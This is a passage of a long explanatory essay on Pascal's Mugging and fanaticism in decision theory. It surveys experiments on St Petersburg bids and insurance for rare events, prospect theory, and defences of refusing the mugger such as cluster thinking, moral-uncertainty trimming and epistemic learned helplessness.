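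*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues, without assuming Separability, that nobody can reject fanaticism in full generality while accepting that preferences never run in a circle, that a minimal dominance principle holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. *Evaluating the Infinite* also helps fanatics by assigning precise infinite values to many endless games, so that a 50% chance of playing one is worth half as much as playing it. This weakens the case for bounded utility, but it cannot make full Separability tenable, because the contradiction with the two coins does not depend on how anyone values the games.

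### What fanaticism costs

The endless games also let a trader take a fanatic's money. In Kosonen's example, the fanatic holds the better of two St Petersburg games and knows she will pay $100 to swap it for a fresh play of the other once she sees its result. To prevent this, she pays $50 now to keep her game, though she could keep it for nothing by declining the swap.

Beckstead and Thomas add that a fanatic is likely to become obsessed with infinity, giving up any finite good for a tiny chance of an infinite one. They imagine descendants of ours who could build a utopia but instead use nearly all their resources to look for infinite value. These people are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, but they keep looking as long as any doubt remains.

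Someone who thinks timidity is probably correct may still be committed to fanaticism. Suppose she handles her uncertainty about theories of value by maximising expected utility, and respects any preference that all the theories share. Her own utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs. If one theory has no upper limit on utility, neither does the sum, so even a little credence in fanaticism makes her a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas suggest this may be a reason to handle such uncertainty differently.

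### Would a fanatic pay the mugger?

A reader commenting on *Summary*, a forum post that summarises Wilkinson's paper, asked whether Wilkinson would really hand over his wallet. His defence of fanaticism does not commit him to doing so in Bostrom's version, where the mugger offers happy days to Pascal alone. Wilkinson is concerned with moral choices, and he grants that a person choosing for herself may reasonably care how her one short life actually turns out. This reply does not work for Yudkowsky's version, because that mugger threatens other people.

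A fanatic might also refuse because a mugger, unlike positronium, can respond to how people treat him, so paying encourages more threats. A few more lost wallets are negligible beside 3^^^^3 lives, so this justifies refusing only if a policy of refusal also makes vast harms less likely, for instance by making such threats pointless. She would have to judge whether that effect outweighs the risk of defying this mugger. She could also look for a better use of the money. If giving five dollars to Dyson's researchers would raise the chance of infinite value slightly more than paying the mugger would, an infinity-obsessed donor would turn down any finite offer from him and fund the research, even though it is similarly unlikely to work.

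People who refuse because the chance is too small face a conflict that doesn't depend on expected utility theory. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, replying to Beckstead and Thomas in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), argues that people can do without formal decision theory when it leads to paradox, as they did for most of history. But someone who has never heard of utility may still find each of the devil's trades an obvious improvement and the final ticket an obvious mistake. She will then have to give up one of those judgements or the assumption that a series of improvements leaves her better off.

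## What do people do when the theory's verdict seems insane?

Most people faced with the mugger refuse to pay and assume that something is wrong with the argument, even if they can't say what. Yudkowsky himself writes in *Pascal’s Mugging* that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay. It doesn't feel to him as though 3^^^^3 lives are at stake, even at a tiny probability.

Yudkowsky then asks how he can tell that the theory's answer is wrong. A mind that worked strictly by the Solomonoff prior would calculate the expected utilities and act on the result, with no misgivings about paying and no reason to look for excuses. He does have misgivings, so he infers that his mind works differently and that he must be checking the theory's answer against some other standard. He doesn't know what that standard is, but he writes that he might have a solution if he could formalise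 it.

He guesses that he may have an instinct against arguments that "anyone could make", may dislike any plan that ends in a loss in the most likely case, or may ignore probabilities that are small enough. A commenter under the post wrote that if he took such threats seriously, anyone could control him by making unfounded assertions with big enough numbers in them, and word would get around.

Yudkowsky also allows that he may be the one who is wrong. Whether he should trust his reaction is a separate question from what causes it. Psychologists and economists have tested how people respond to long shots, so there is evidence about the cause beyond introspection.

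### Bids for the St Petersburg game

Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, asked people to bid for a St Petersburg game that pays $1 if a coin lands heads on the first toss, $2 if the first heads comes on the second toss, $4 if it comes on the third, and so on. A week in advance, they gave 20 students $5 or $10 so that the money would feel like the students' own. After each student bid, the experimenters drew a price at random. If the bid was higher than the price, the student paid the price and played. Bidding low could not lower the price, so nobody had a reason to bid less than the game was worth to them.

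The median bid was $1.75. Another 220 people, most of them newspaper readers who had volunteered for surveys, said what they would pay to play the game. Their median answer was $1.50, and the answers ranged from nothing to $50,000. About three in ten offered exactly $1, the smallest prize, and only a quarter offered more than $2.

These bids are far lower than philosophers had guessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement with Ian Hacking's estimate that few people would pay even $25, and Hájek and Jackson put the limit at $20. Their version of the game has prizes twice as large, but doubling the measured bids still gives less than $4.

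Hayden and Platt also tested versions with a maximum prize. A cap of $8 gives the game an expected value of $2.50, and a cap of $32,768 raises that to $8.50. The typical bid was $1.50 or $2 at every cap. People have no reason to doubt that an experimenter can pay $8, so distrust of the house can't be the main reason they bid so little.

The researchers favour the explanation that people judge the game by its median result. Half the time the player wins $1 and half the time $2 or more, so the median lies between $1 and $2, with or without a cap. People also bid more per play when offered 10, 100 or 1,000 plays. This fits the explanation, because a long series will probably include a few big wins, which raise the median winnings per play. If people had bid low because each extra dollar meant less to them, they should have bid less per play in a longer series.

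Someone who judges the mugger's offer in this way will refuse it however much he promises, which is close to what Yudkowsky guessed was most likely. The reasons people gave are consistent with this. Of 254 written comments, 105 mentioned the chance of a particular result, such as breaking even. Eight mentioned distrust or limits on how much money anyone has, and another eight mentioned the shape of their utility function.

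Hayden and Platt argue that the game's expected value is undefined, so no bid conflicts with the theory and there is no paradox. Their own results make this unconvincing, because the capped games have ordinary expected values and people ignored those too.

Expertise seems to make little difference to the bids. Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave (1989), in *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found that experts and novices both bid in line with a simple rule of thumb, which is to guess when the first heads will come and bid what it would pay. (Researchers have since put the game to language models, in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026).)

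### When the long shot is a loss

The median rule does much worse when the unlikely outcome is bad. Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008), in *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, ran the game for real money with a limit on the number of tosses. When the limit was three tosses, players could pay €2.75 for a game with an expected value of €3, and 80 per cent did. As the limit rose, more of them refused.

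Fifteen students at a German university later faced the same games in reverse. In the nine-toss version, a student who agreed to play received €9 and then had to pay back €2 if the first heads came on the first toss, €4 if it came on the second, and so on up to €512 on the ninth. She had a better than seven-in-eight chance of coming out ahead, but the small chance of losing hundreds of euros made the expected value zero.

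The students refused more often as the number of tosses went up, even though each extra toss added a euro to the payment for playing. A student who judged by the median, or who ignored the least likely outcomes, would have liked the longer games best. Fifty others showed the same pattern when they could shorten a wait in a laboratory cabin at the risk of making it much longer. A general dislike of risk doesn't explain this well, because in a control group 27 of 36 students preferred gambling with their waiting time to playing safe.

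These samples are small, and the least likely outcome in any of the games had a probability of 1 in 512, far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's Mugging. Still, the results suggest that people can dismiss an unlikely prize yet worry about an equally unlikely loss. People may therefore react differently to Bostrom's promise and Yudkowsky's threat, even though decision theorists usually treat them as two versions of one problem.

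### Ignored or overweighted

Prospect theory, the best-known account of how people actually choose between gambles, allows for both reactions. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) divides a choice into two stages. In the first, called editing, a person simplifies the options. She may round a 49 per cent chance of 101 to an even chance of 100, and may discard extremely unlikely outcomes. In the second, she evaluates what is left by multiplying the value of each outcome by a decision weight, and she usually gives small probabilities too much weight.

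In one of Kahneman and Tversky's questions, 72 per cent of people preferred a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds to getting 5 for certain. When the question was about losses, 83 per cent preferred losing 5 for certain to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. So people buy both lottery tickets and insurance, and they refuse the mugger not just because they dislike long odds. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people either ignore highly unlikely events or give them too much weight.

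Which of these Pascal does makes all the difference. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted curves to people's choices. On those curves, a probability of 10^-16 gets a decision weight of about 1.7 × 10^-10, nearly two million times too much, while the value of x happy days grows as x^0.88. The offer of 10^18 happy days then comes out as

1.7 × 10^-10 × (10^18)^0.88 ≈ 1.2 million.

Losing the wallet counts for 2.25, because the fitted curves weigh losses more heavily than gains. The curves would make Pascal even keener to pay than expected utility theory would, unless he had already discarded the chance while editing. This is an extrapolation, because nobody fitted the curves to odds like the mugger's. But al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009), in *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, raise the same difficulty about insurance. They point out that the usual weighting functions account for people's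 overweighting of unlikely events but not for their habit of ignoring extremely unlikely ones. Someone who followed such a function would insure fully against any sufficiently improbable loss, even at an unfair price, and real people do not.

Studies of insurance show that people split into two groups when a loss is unlikely. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money to insure against losing $4. Average bids were close to the expected loss until the probability of losing fell to 1 per cent. At that probability, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. When the researchers raised the loss to $40, the split persisted through 50 rounds.

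Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, used larger stakes and much smaller probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Among participants who had only vague information about the probability of a loss, a thousandfold increase in that probability had almost no effect on what they would pay. The amount depended much more on how worried they were than on how likely they thought the loss was.

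If people treat the mugger's threat in the same way, their response will depend on whether he frightens them, and hardly at all on whether they give the threat a probability of 10^-13 or 10^-16. Yudkowsky's mugger talks about magic powers from outside the Matrix, which presumably worries very few people, so they ignore his threat. A more frightening mugger with an equally improbable story might persuade more people to pay.

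*Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events*, by Kunreuther and Pauly, reports a hurricane-insurance experiment in which 63 per cent of participants behaved consistently with expected utility theory. Kunreuther and Pauly could not tell whether the participants were actually reasoning that way. The participants also knew the probability and size of the loss, which nobody knows in Pascal's mugging.

People can also start attending to a risk when someone describes it differently. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, study the effect of giving the chance of a loss over many years instead of one, which can make people more willing to buy protection such as flood insurance. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a flood is a 26 per cent chance over 30 years. Giving the chance over a longer period would not help the mugger much, because even if Pascal met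 a new mugger every day for 80 years, each with an independent 10^-16 chance of being honest, the chance that any of them was honest would be about three in a trillion.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

There seems to be no published experiment in which ordinary people consider a tiny chance of saving a vast number of lives. The closest experiments use much better odds. *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving* had 1,506 British adults choose between charities that were very likely to succeed and charities whose chance of success was small and hard to quantify. The researchers found little or no evidence that any of the traits they tested, including numeracy, empathy, optimism and attitudes to risk, predicted the choice.

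*Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, discusses how people judge versions of the trolley problem with uncertain outcomes. In the standard version, killing one person saves five. In related experiments, people treated a chance of harming several people much like the certainty of harming fewer when the expected number harmed was the same. They departed from expected value when the number of people saved was uncertain. This is some evidence that people don't simply multiply lives by probabilities, but it isn't evidence about how they treat odds of one in 10 quadrillion.

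The claim that hardly anyone would pay the mugger is plausible, but it rests mainly on what philosophers and forum users say about themselves. Nobody has measured how many people would pay, or whether they become more or less willing as the mugger promises more.

### What might lie behind the refusal

Part of the explanation may be that very large numbers have little effect on people's feelings. Yudkowsky remarks that most people imagine an "infinite" God who is nowhere near as large as 3^^^^3, and that eternal life in heaven is much less intimidating than 3^^^^3 years on a cloud. If 3^^^^3 deaths feel no worse to someone than a billion, then at odds of one in 10 quadrillion the threat feels like an expected one ten-millionth of a death, and she can comfortably keep her five dollars. Her feelings work like a low ceiling on utility, although she never chose one and would agree that 3^^^^3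 deaths are much worse than a billion. The experiments with capped prizes fit this, since people hardly noticed the difference between a top prize of $8 and one of $32,768. They aren't a clean test, though, because the bigger prizes were also less likely.

The reason people give most readily is that they don't trust the mugger. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post said that someone who opens a conversation with an outrageous lie for profit cannot be trusted about anything else. Readers may remain suspicious even when a thought experiment specifies the probability. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, researchers told participants that certain outcomes of a moral dilemma "will" happen. Participants mostly gave those outcomes a probability below 100 per cent, and their estimates correlated with their choices. A reader who is told that Pascal's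 credence is 10^-16 may likewise treat the probability as zero.

But the probability Pascal gives the mugger's story already takes ordinary suspicion into account. To explain the refusal, suspicion would have to make people refuse before they multiply that probability by the payoff. Yudkowsky's instinct against arguments that anyone could make would do this, since it depends on the kind of argument the mugger makes rather than on how likely his story is. No experiment described here tests for such an instinct, and in the St Petersburg studies nobody was trying to cheat the players.

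Habit and social conformity are even more speculative explanations. Most people have never given money to someone who claims to be a wizard, and they would be embarrassed to tell their family if they did. Habit and embarrassment probably do keep people away from strange schemes, including good ones, but none of these experiments separates their effects from the other explanations. Researchers could look for the effect of conformity by comparing what people bid in private with what they bid in front of friends.

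Finally, a person may never start the calculation. The philosopher William James wrote in 1896 that a hypothesis is "live" for someone only if it strikes her as a real possibility, and that Pascal's Wager doesn't persuade people who have no inclination to believe in masses and holy water. The mugger's story is not live for most people. Kahneman and Tversky's editing stage describes something similar, and the people who would pay nothing for insurance may also have never started the calculation. Their bids alone can't confirm this, because someone who did the calculation with a probability of zero would also bid nothing.

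### Refusing first and looking for the error later

In his post, Yudkowsky first knows that he won't pay the mugger and then looks for a principle that would explain why. He considers a penalty on running time and memory, for example, because it would give the answer he has already settled on. Someone consciously applying one of the repairs to expected utility theory would instead begin with a rule, such as Monton's threshold, and refuse because the mugger's promise fell below it.

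The first commenter under the post gave several reasons for refusing: there aren't 3^^^3 people, no machine could simulate even one person, and nobody has such magic powers. The commenter added that even if you reject all of these, the mugger might kill the people after you pay, or spare them if you refuse. Someone who argues like this would be unlikely to pay if one of the reasons were refuted.

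The clearest example comes from a respondent to Hayden and Platt's survey, who wrote that "a completely rational person would pay anything to play the game" because its expected utility is infinite. The respondent bid $1.50, the same as the median, and attributed the difference to an aversion to risk or loss. The comment contains no calculation that leads from this aversion to $1.50, so the bid looks more like falling back than like following a rival principle. Falling back means returning to ordinary behaviour when a theory one accepts gives a verdict that seems insane. The ordinary behaviour comes from pre-theoretic judgements, which people hold before, and independently of, any theory of rational choice.

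Expected utility theory began in the same way. Daniel Bernoulli took it for granted that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his chance in the St Petersburg game for twenty ducats. He proposed that extra money is worth less to a person the more he already has, which brought the theory into line with that judgment.

Nobody has found a theory that fits how people choose, though people may be following one without knowing it. The median rule matches most St Petersburg bids, but under it the German students would have played the longest of their reversed games, and homeowners would never insure against fire. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold fits the people who pay nothing for insurance, but not those who pay many times the expected loss. Hayden and Platt themselves suspect that people have several strategies and sometimes combine them. More than one of these strategies would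 lead someone to refuse the mugger, which may be why people keep refusing after they stop believing a particular explanation. A reader who refused because the mugger's claim was improbable, and then learned how little that helps against a googolplex lives, would most likely keep her money and look for another reason.

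## Is it reasonable to trust the intuition over the theory?

People often know that an argument has gone wrong before they know where. Someone who reads a "proof" that 1 equals 2 is right to reject it before she finds the step that divides by zero. Similarly, a person may be reasonable to refuse the mugger even if each reason she gives fails and she seems to be making excuses. Several writers have defended the refusal in roughly this way, on different grounds.

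### Being surer of the verdict than of the theory

The mugger's argument depends on at least three premises: that Pascal should maximise expected utility, that his utility has no upper limit, and that his credence in the mugger is high enough for the prize on offer. The simplest defence of trusting the intuition is that if Pascal is surer that he should keep his wallet than that all three premises are true, he should reject at least one of them. G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world in the same way, arguing that he was surer that he had hands than that their premises were true.

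Suppose Pascal is 90 per cent sure of each of the three premises and treats them as independent, so he is 73 per cent sure that all three are true. He has separately formed a view about whether he should refuse to pay. He then notices that the premises together imply he should pay, so he rules out the possibility that all three are true and refusing is still right. If he keeps the remaining possibilities in the same proportions, his new credences depend on how sure he was that he should refuse.

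| His credence afterwards that | If he was 99% sure he should refuse | If he was 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| he should refuse | 96% | 29% |
| all three premises are true | 3% | 52% |
| any particular premise is true | 64% | 82% |

In the first case he keeps his wallet. He is almost certain that one of the premises is false, though he finds each one more likely true than false. People who refuse to pay but can't say what is wrong with the argument are in roughly this position. In the second case he should conclude that he probably ought to pay.

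The philosopher John Rawls used the term reflective equilibrium for the method of revising principles to fit judgements about cases, and judgements to fit principles, until the two agree. *Culturally Variant Intuitions*, a blog post, similarly describes much of moral thinking as finding and resolving contradictions among convictions at different levels of abstraction. No level automatically takes priority. Daniel Bernoulli revised the theory to fit a judgement about a coin game, but people have also given up strong judgements, such as the conviction that foreigners matter less, because they conflicted with a principle.

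The table makes Pascal's refusal look easier to justify than it is, because it leaves out other principles that refusal puts in doubt, such as the principle that a series of improvements leaves a person better off. He may be 99 per cent sure of those too. He can still end up refusing, but he has to weigh his firm judgement against those principles as well as the doubtful theory.

### When a theory one barely believes takes over

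Even if Pascal is nearly sure that the mugger's argument fails, he still has to decide what to do with the remaining doubt. In the first case above he gives the three premises a combined credence of 2.6 per cent. If they are true, paying is worth a net 99 utils on Bostrom's figures. If they are false, suppose that paying simply loses 1 util. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

0.026 × 99 − 0.974 × 1 ≈ 1.6 utils,

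so he should pay after all.

Philosophers call this method maximising expected choiceworthiness. Each moral theory scores each act, and the agent weights the scores by her credence in each theory and picks the act with the highest total. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one room of a burning building. The robot can see a collapsed person in the room on the right. The room on the left has four residents, who are as likely to be out as in. A utilitarian theory favours the room on the left, where the robot would save two people on average. A theory of strict duties favours the person the robot can see, and scores the two choices on a much larger scale.

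| | Utilitarian score (99% credence) | Duty-based score (1% credence) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it has 99 per cent credence in a theory that favours going left. With these scores, it would go right whenever its credence in the duty-based theory was above about 1 in 9,000.

Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism too, but they mean a fault in the method of combining theories. A method is k-fanatical if, for any set of theories and any list of acts, adding new theories with a total credence of at most k can determine the final ranking of the acts. That ranking must be the one the new theories would give by themselves, and the original theories must give a different one. A method that is k-fanatical for every k, however small, is "Pascalian".

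Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian. For example, suppose the original theories together put act A ahead of act B by 1 point. Adding a theory with a credence of one in a million will reverse the order if that theory puts B ahead by a million points.

Szabo and colleagues propose two safer methods. A trimmed mean drops the theories that give an act its lowest and highest scores, up to a chosen share of credence at each end, and averages the rest. If Pascal trims 10 per cent, he drops the mugger's premises and keeps his wallet. But theories whose combined credence is larger than the trimmed share can still dominate the average. A weighted median is never fanatical, but once one theory has more than half of an agent's credence, no other theory affects the result. Someone who was 51 per cent sure of a theory on which animals don't matter could then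 treat them as cruelly as she liked. Szabo and colleagues admit that this may be a serious drawback and suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

Pascal could also deny the method's assumption that the theories' scores share a common scale. Or he could use the original defence against the method, since he may be surer that he should keep his wallet than that he should maximise expected choiceworthiness. This is consistent, but he then has to reject maximising both when choosing between gambles and when choosing between theories.

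### Mistakes in the argument

People can also refuse because arguments often contain mistakes, without claiming to know which premise is false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what the chance of a mistake does to very small probabilities. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster X, the result is really the probability of X if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability is

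P(X) = P(X if sound) × P(sound) + P(X if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to her estimate, so she should think the catastrophe about a thousand times more likely than the report states.

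A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

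Pascal can try to use the same reasoning against the mugger. Suppose he gives only a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument for paying is sound, and thinks that if it is unsound, paying will just lose him his wallet. The expected gain falls from 100 utils to 0.1, less than the wallet is worth, so he refuses. But the mugger can multiply his promise by a thousand and bring the expected gain back to 100. Any fixed chance of error only changes how large the prize has to be. Doubt about the argument would justify refusing every offer only if the chance that it is sound shrank as the prize grew, or if paying could lead to an equally vast loss when the argument is wrong.

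The possibility of error can even help the mugger. Suppose Pascal uses Hanson's leverage penalty to reduce the probability of the mugger's story to 10^-100. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that this reasoning is flawed, in which case his original figure of 10^-16 would be right, his overall credence should be about 10^-19. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that correcting an error could as easily lower an estimate as raise it. They answer that when an estimate is already extremely low, almost any other value is higher.

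### Sequence and cluster thinking

For doubt about an argument to keep someone from paying the mugger, there must therefore be a limit on how much the argument can count. Karnofsky defends such a limit in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of the decision, puts in her best guess for each part, and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs their recommendations by how robust each one is, meaning how likely it is to survive more information and thought. Under cluster thinking, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

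He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. To allow for error, the sequence thinker halves her estimate for the vaccines twice, and cuts her estimate for the research by 95, 75, 80 and 95 per cent in turn. This leaves the vaccines with a quarter of their original score and the research with 1/8,000. The research still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, as it could easily be when the possible benefit is the colonisation of space. The cluster thinker counts that estimate as only one point in favour of the research. She weighs it against the vaccine charity's better organisation, its support among experts and the good record of similar charities, and chooses the vaccines.

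A cluster thinker can refuse to pay the mugger anything, because his enormous number comes from a single shaky perspective. Karnofsky gives several reasons for thinking this way. If one component of a forecasting system gave a result 10^10 times larger than the others, its designers would suspect a coding error. One wrong guess in a long series can also make the final answer badly wrong. Hanson listed ten conditions for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) to be worthwhile, and gave each a probability of 50 to 80 per cent. If the correct probability for just one were 1 in 100,000, the final answer would be at least 50,000 times too high.

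Karnofsky also imagines a drunk person who has thought of a clever argument for jumping from a height. She could reduce the expected benefit to allow for being drunk, but she would have to guess the reduction while drunk. She is safer setting an absolute limit on what she will do because of such arguments.

The drunk person is a good model for Pascal, who surely has reason to distrust his own reasoning at odds of one in 10 quadrillion. But the example shows only that fallible people need such a limit. Karnofsky regards both sequence thinking and cluster thinking as approximations to an ideal way of combining beliefs. He admits that the limit can have odd results, such as giving equal weight to "Charity A seems like the better organisation" and "Charity B's goal is 200 billion times as important". He also thinks that most people give far too much weight to what seems normal, and that the world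 needs more sequence thinking because it leads to ideas that people would never reach by following conventional opinion.

### Planning for the next mugger

If Pascal pays anyone who names a large enough number, he is easy to exploit, so perhaps he should adopt a policy of refusing. In Russell's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld asks him to decide today how he will treat the muggers he meets tomorrow. Pascal agrees to bind himself to whatever plan he now thinks has the highest expected utility, even if he later changes his mind.

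If Pascal could be sure of forming the right credence in every encounter, planning ahead would not change what he should do. Each mugger would promise enough to make paying the better bet, so the best plan would be to pay them all. On Bostrom's figures, Pascal would lose 365 utils in a year of daily muggings and gain an expected 36,500.

Arnauld's argument from the mistakes Pascal will make in the alley is more successful. Suppose a mugger's true chance of being honest is 10^-15, and Pascal is equally likely to guess 10^-16, 10^-15 or 10^-14. His guesses average 3.7 × 10^-15, nearly four times too high, because guessing ten times too high raises the average far more than guessing ten times too low lowers it. He therefore has some reason to plan to refuse offers that will look attractive at the time. Arnauld thinks donors who compare mosquito nets with a speculative project may also need to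 scale down their estimates of very small chances, even though nobody is trying to cheat them. But no such correction is enough to make Pascal refuse every offer.

A policy of refusal therefore needs support from outside Pascal's calculations. Part of it may come from how easily anyone can invent a high-stakes story, which the philosopher David Thorstad calls the naming game. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), he imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and another in which a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings. He argues that the right response is to ask how plausible each story is, rather than to invent equally good futures to balance them. He would readily give the carol future a probability below 10^-100.

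Low probabilities are also mathematically necessary here. If at most one of a billion stories about the future can be true, their probabilities can average no more than one in a billion. Thorstad concludes that a specific, unsupported claim should start with a tiny probability, and that anyone who wants to give it a higher one must produce evidence. When an argument depends on three independent claims, giving each "at least a small chance" of 1 per cent leaves only a one-in-a-million chance that all three are true.

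Thorstad's real target is longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a leading moral priority. Many arguments for it assume that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk of extinction will fall sharply and stay low. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied under the post that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had argued that showing the time-of-perils hypothesis to be "probably false" isn't enough, since even a 1 per cent chance of enormous stakes makes the expected stakes enormous. He had not been trying to establish the hypothesis's probability. He added that the time of perils is far more credible than the carols, and that neither side can assume its own starting probabilities are the default.

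Chappell is right about the arithmetic, but the naming game still supports Pascal's refusal. The probabilities of incompatible stories can't sum to more than 1, but that limit alone doesn't push the mugger's story below 10^-16, because 10^16 such stories could each have that probability. However, Pascal can give his wallet to only one of the people who might tell him such a story. He has almost no basis for choosing between them, because the only support for their stories is that he can't rule them out. Waiting for a claim with some evidence behind it is at least not arbitrary.

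### Epistemic learned helplessness

The blogger Scott Alexander defends keeping one's beliefs despite persuasive arguments in fields where one can't judge those arguments well. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Alexander, 2019) describes how, as a young man, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. After reading other cranks, who were just as persuasive and contradicted one another, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors. If someone now shows him a good argument for a strange theory in that field, he agrees that it makes sense but doesn't change his mind.

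He points out that this follows from Bayes's rule. If false arguments convince a person as often as true ones do, being convinced is no evidence, and she should keep her prior credence. A slight ability to tell them apart makes little difference. If true arguments convince her 90 per cent of the time and false ones 80 per cent, a conclusion she gave a 1 per cent chance rises to about 1.1 per cent when she finds the argument for it convincing.

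Alexander thinks that for most people, most of the time, acting on strange arguments is a mistake, because any clever talker could then persuade them to do anything. He includes Pascal's Mugging among the arguments that even the smartest people he knows won't act on. He has never heard a coherent argument against it, or met anyone who fully accepts it and lives by it.

A law student commenting under the essay gave a historical example. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the United States Supreme Court upheld a law allowing compulsory sterilisation. According to the student, supporters of such laws had very convincing legal and scientific arguments. Pierce Butler, the only justice to dissent, gave no reasons. The student acknowledged that Butler may just have been lucky.

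Philosophers who have checked every step of the mugger's argument still disagree about which premise to reject. An ordinary reader therefore has good reason not to trust her sense that the argument works, even though it is much shorter than a book of ancient history and she can check each step if she is careful. Alexander describes refusing to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right, which goes further than his reasoning supports. Ignoring an argument doesn't change a person's credence, and if that credence is 1 per cent, a large enough prize can still dominate her calculations, so she also needs Karnofsky's limit.

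Alexander admits that the habit has a drawback. People who lack it are more likely to become cranks, or worse, but only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

### Numbers nobody can picture

These defences treat the feeling that paying is wrong as evidence, but some philosophers doubt that such feelings are reliable when the numbers are huge. John Broome writes that "we have no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about very large numbers". He was writing about tens of billions of people, far fewer than the mugger threatens. The same doubt applies to tiny probabilities. Few people can feel any difference between one in a billion and one in 10 quadrillion, although the first is ten million times as likely.

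In *Intuitions about large number cases*, Pummer (2013) tries to answer Broome. Many people judge that no number of minute-long, mildly painful hangnails, each suffered by a different person, could be worse than two years of torture for one person. Nobody can picture billions of years of hangnails, but people can picture 4 years' worth, then 8, 16 and so on up to 128 or more, and many find that their confidence doesn't fade as the total grows. Pummer argues that if some larger number would change their minds, their confidence should start to fall before they reach it, so they have reason to think they would keep their judgement even if they could picture any number.

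The method gives less support to someone who refuses the mugger. She can picture a 10^-16 chance of 1,000 happy days, then of 10,000, then of a million, and be equally sure each time that it isn't worth a wallet. But expected utility theory also implies that she should refuse these offers, and any other offer below 10^16 days. Her confidence in the cases she can picture is therefore no evidence about the larger offers, which the theory implies she should accept.

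Mogensen (2022) addresses the sceptics' case more directly in *Against Large Number Scepticism* and finds it unconvincing, after considering evidence such as people's diminishing sensitivity to the number of lives lost or saved. Another possible reply comes from *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, a forum post that separates intuitions that predict something from intuitions that express what a person values. A prediction needs a good track record, but it is less clear that values should be tested for reliability. The refusal to pay seems to involve both kinds of intuition. "He is lying" is a prediction, and a very good one. "I won't give up something real for odds like that" expresses an attitude to risk, and Broome's doubt threatens that attitude only if it depends on failing to grasp how good the prize is.

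### Real dangers

The habit of dismissing long shots can also do practical harm. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in the cold the evening before it broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) suggests that NASA's disdain for the warning may have reflected something like the Pascal's Mugging objection that if a tiny chance of disaster is enough to stop a launch, nobody could ever do anything. The paper defends taking warnings about AI seriously, replying that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny and that risk managers always have to work with rough and disputed estimates.

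Some dangers deserve attention even when they are very unlikely. Ord and colleagues put the chance of a large asteroid impact at around one in a billion per year, yet governments spend large sums on studying the risk. Ord and colleagues argue that an additional one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths is worth investigating, while the same additional chance of a house fire is not. The first case amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. People who fall back on intuition whenever a probability seems absurdly small would miss such dangers.

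### A pint to save humanity

The story in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2020) makes it hard to separate the two kinds of case. A stranger in a pub asks a modern descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on academic papers rather than magic, and from these the two agree that the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years. With a billion people alive at a time, about ten quadrillion (10^16) people could live in the future.

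The mugger then claims that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, and it is £2 short on its electricity bill. Without one more sale, it won't finish the vaccine in time. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance, and the rest of the story a one-in-a-million chance if the plague is real. Together these make 10^-15, so buying the pint saves an expected

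10^-15 × 10^16 = 10 lives.

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of dying out later anyway. This still leaves an expected tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days, for the price of a beer, so he buys it.

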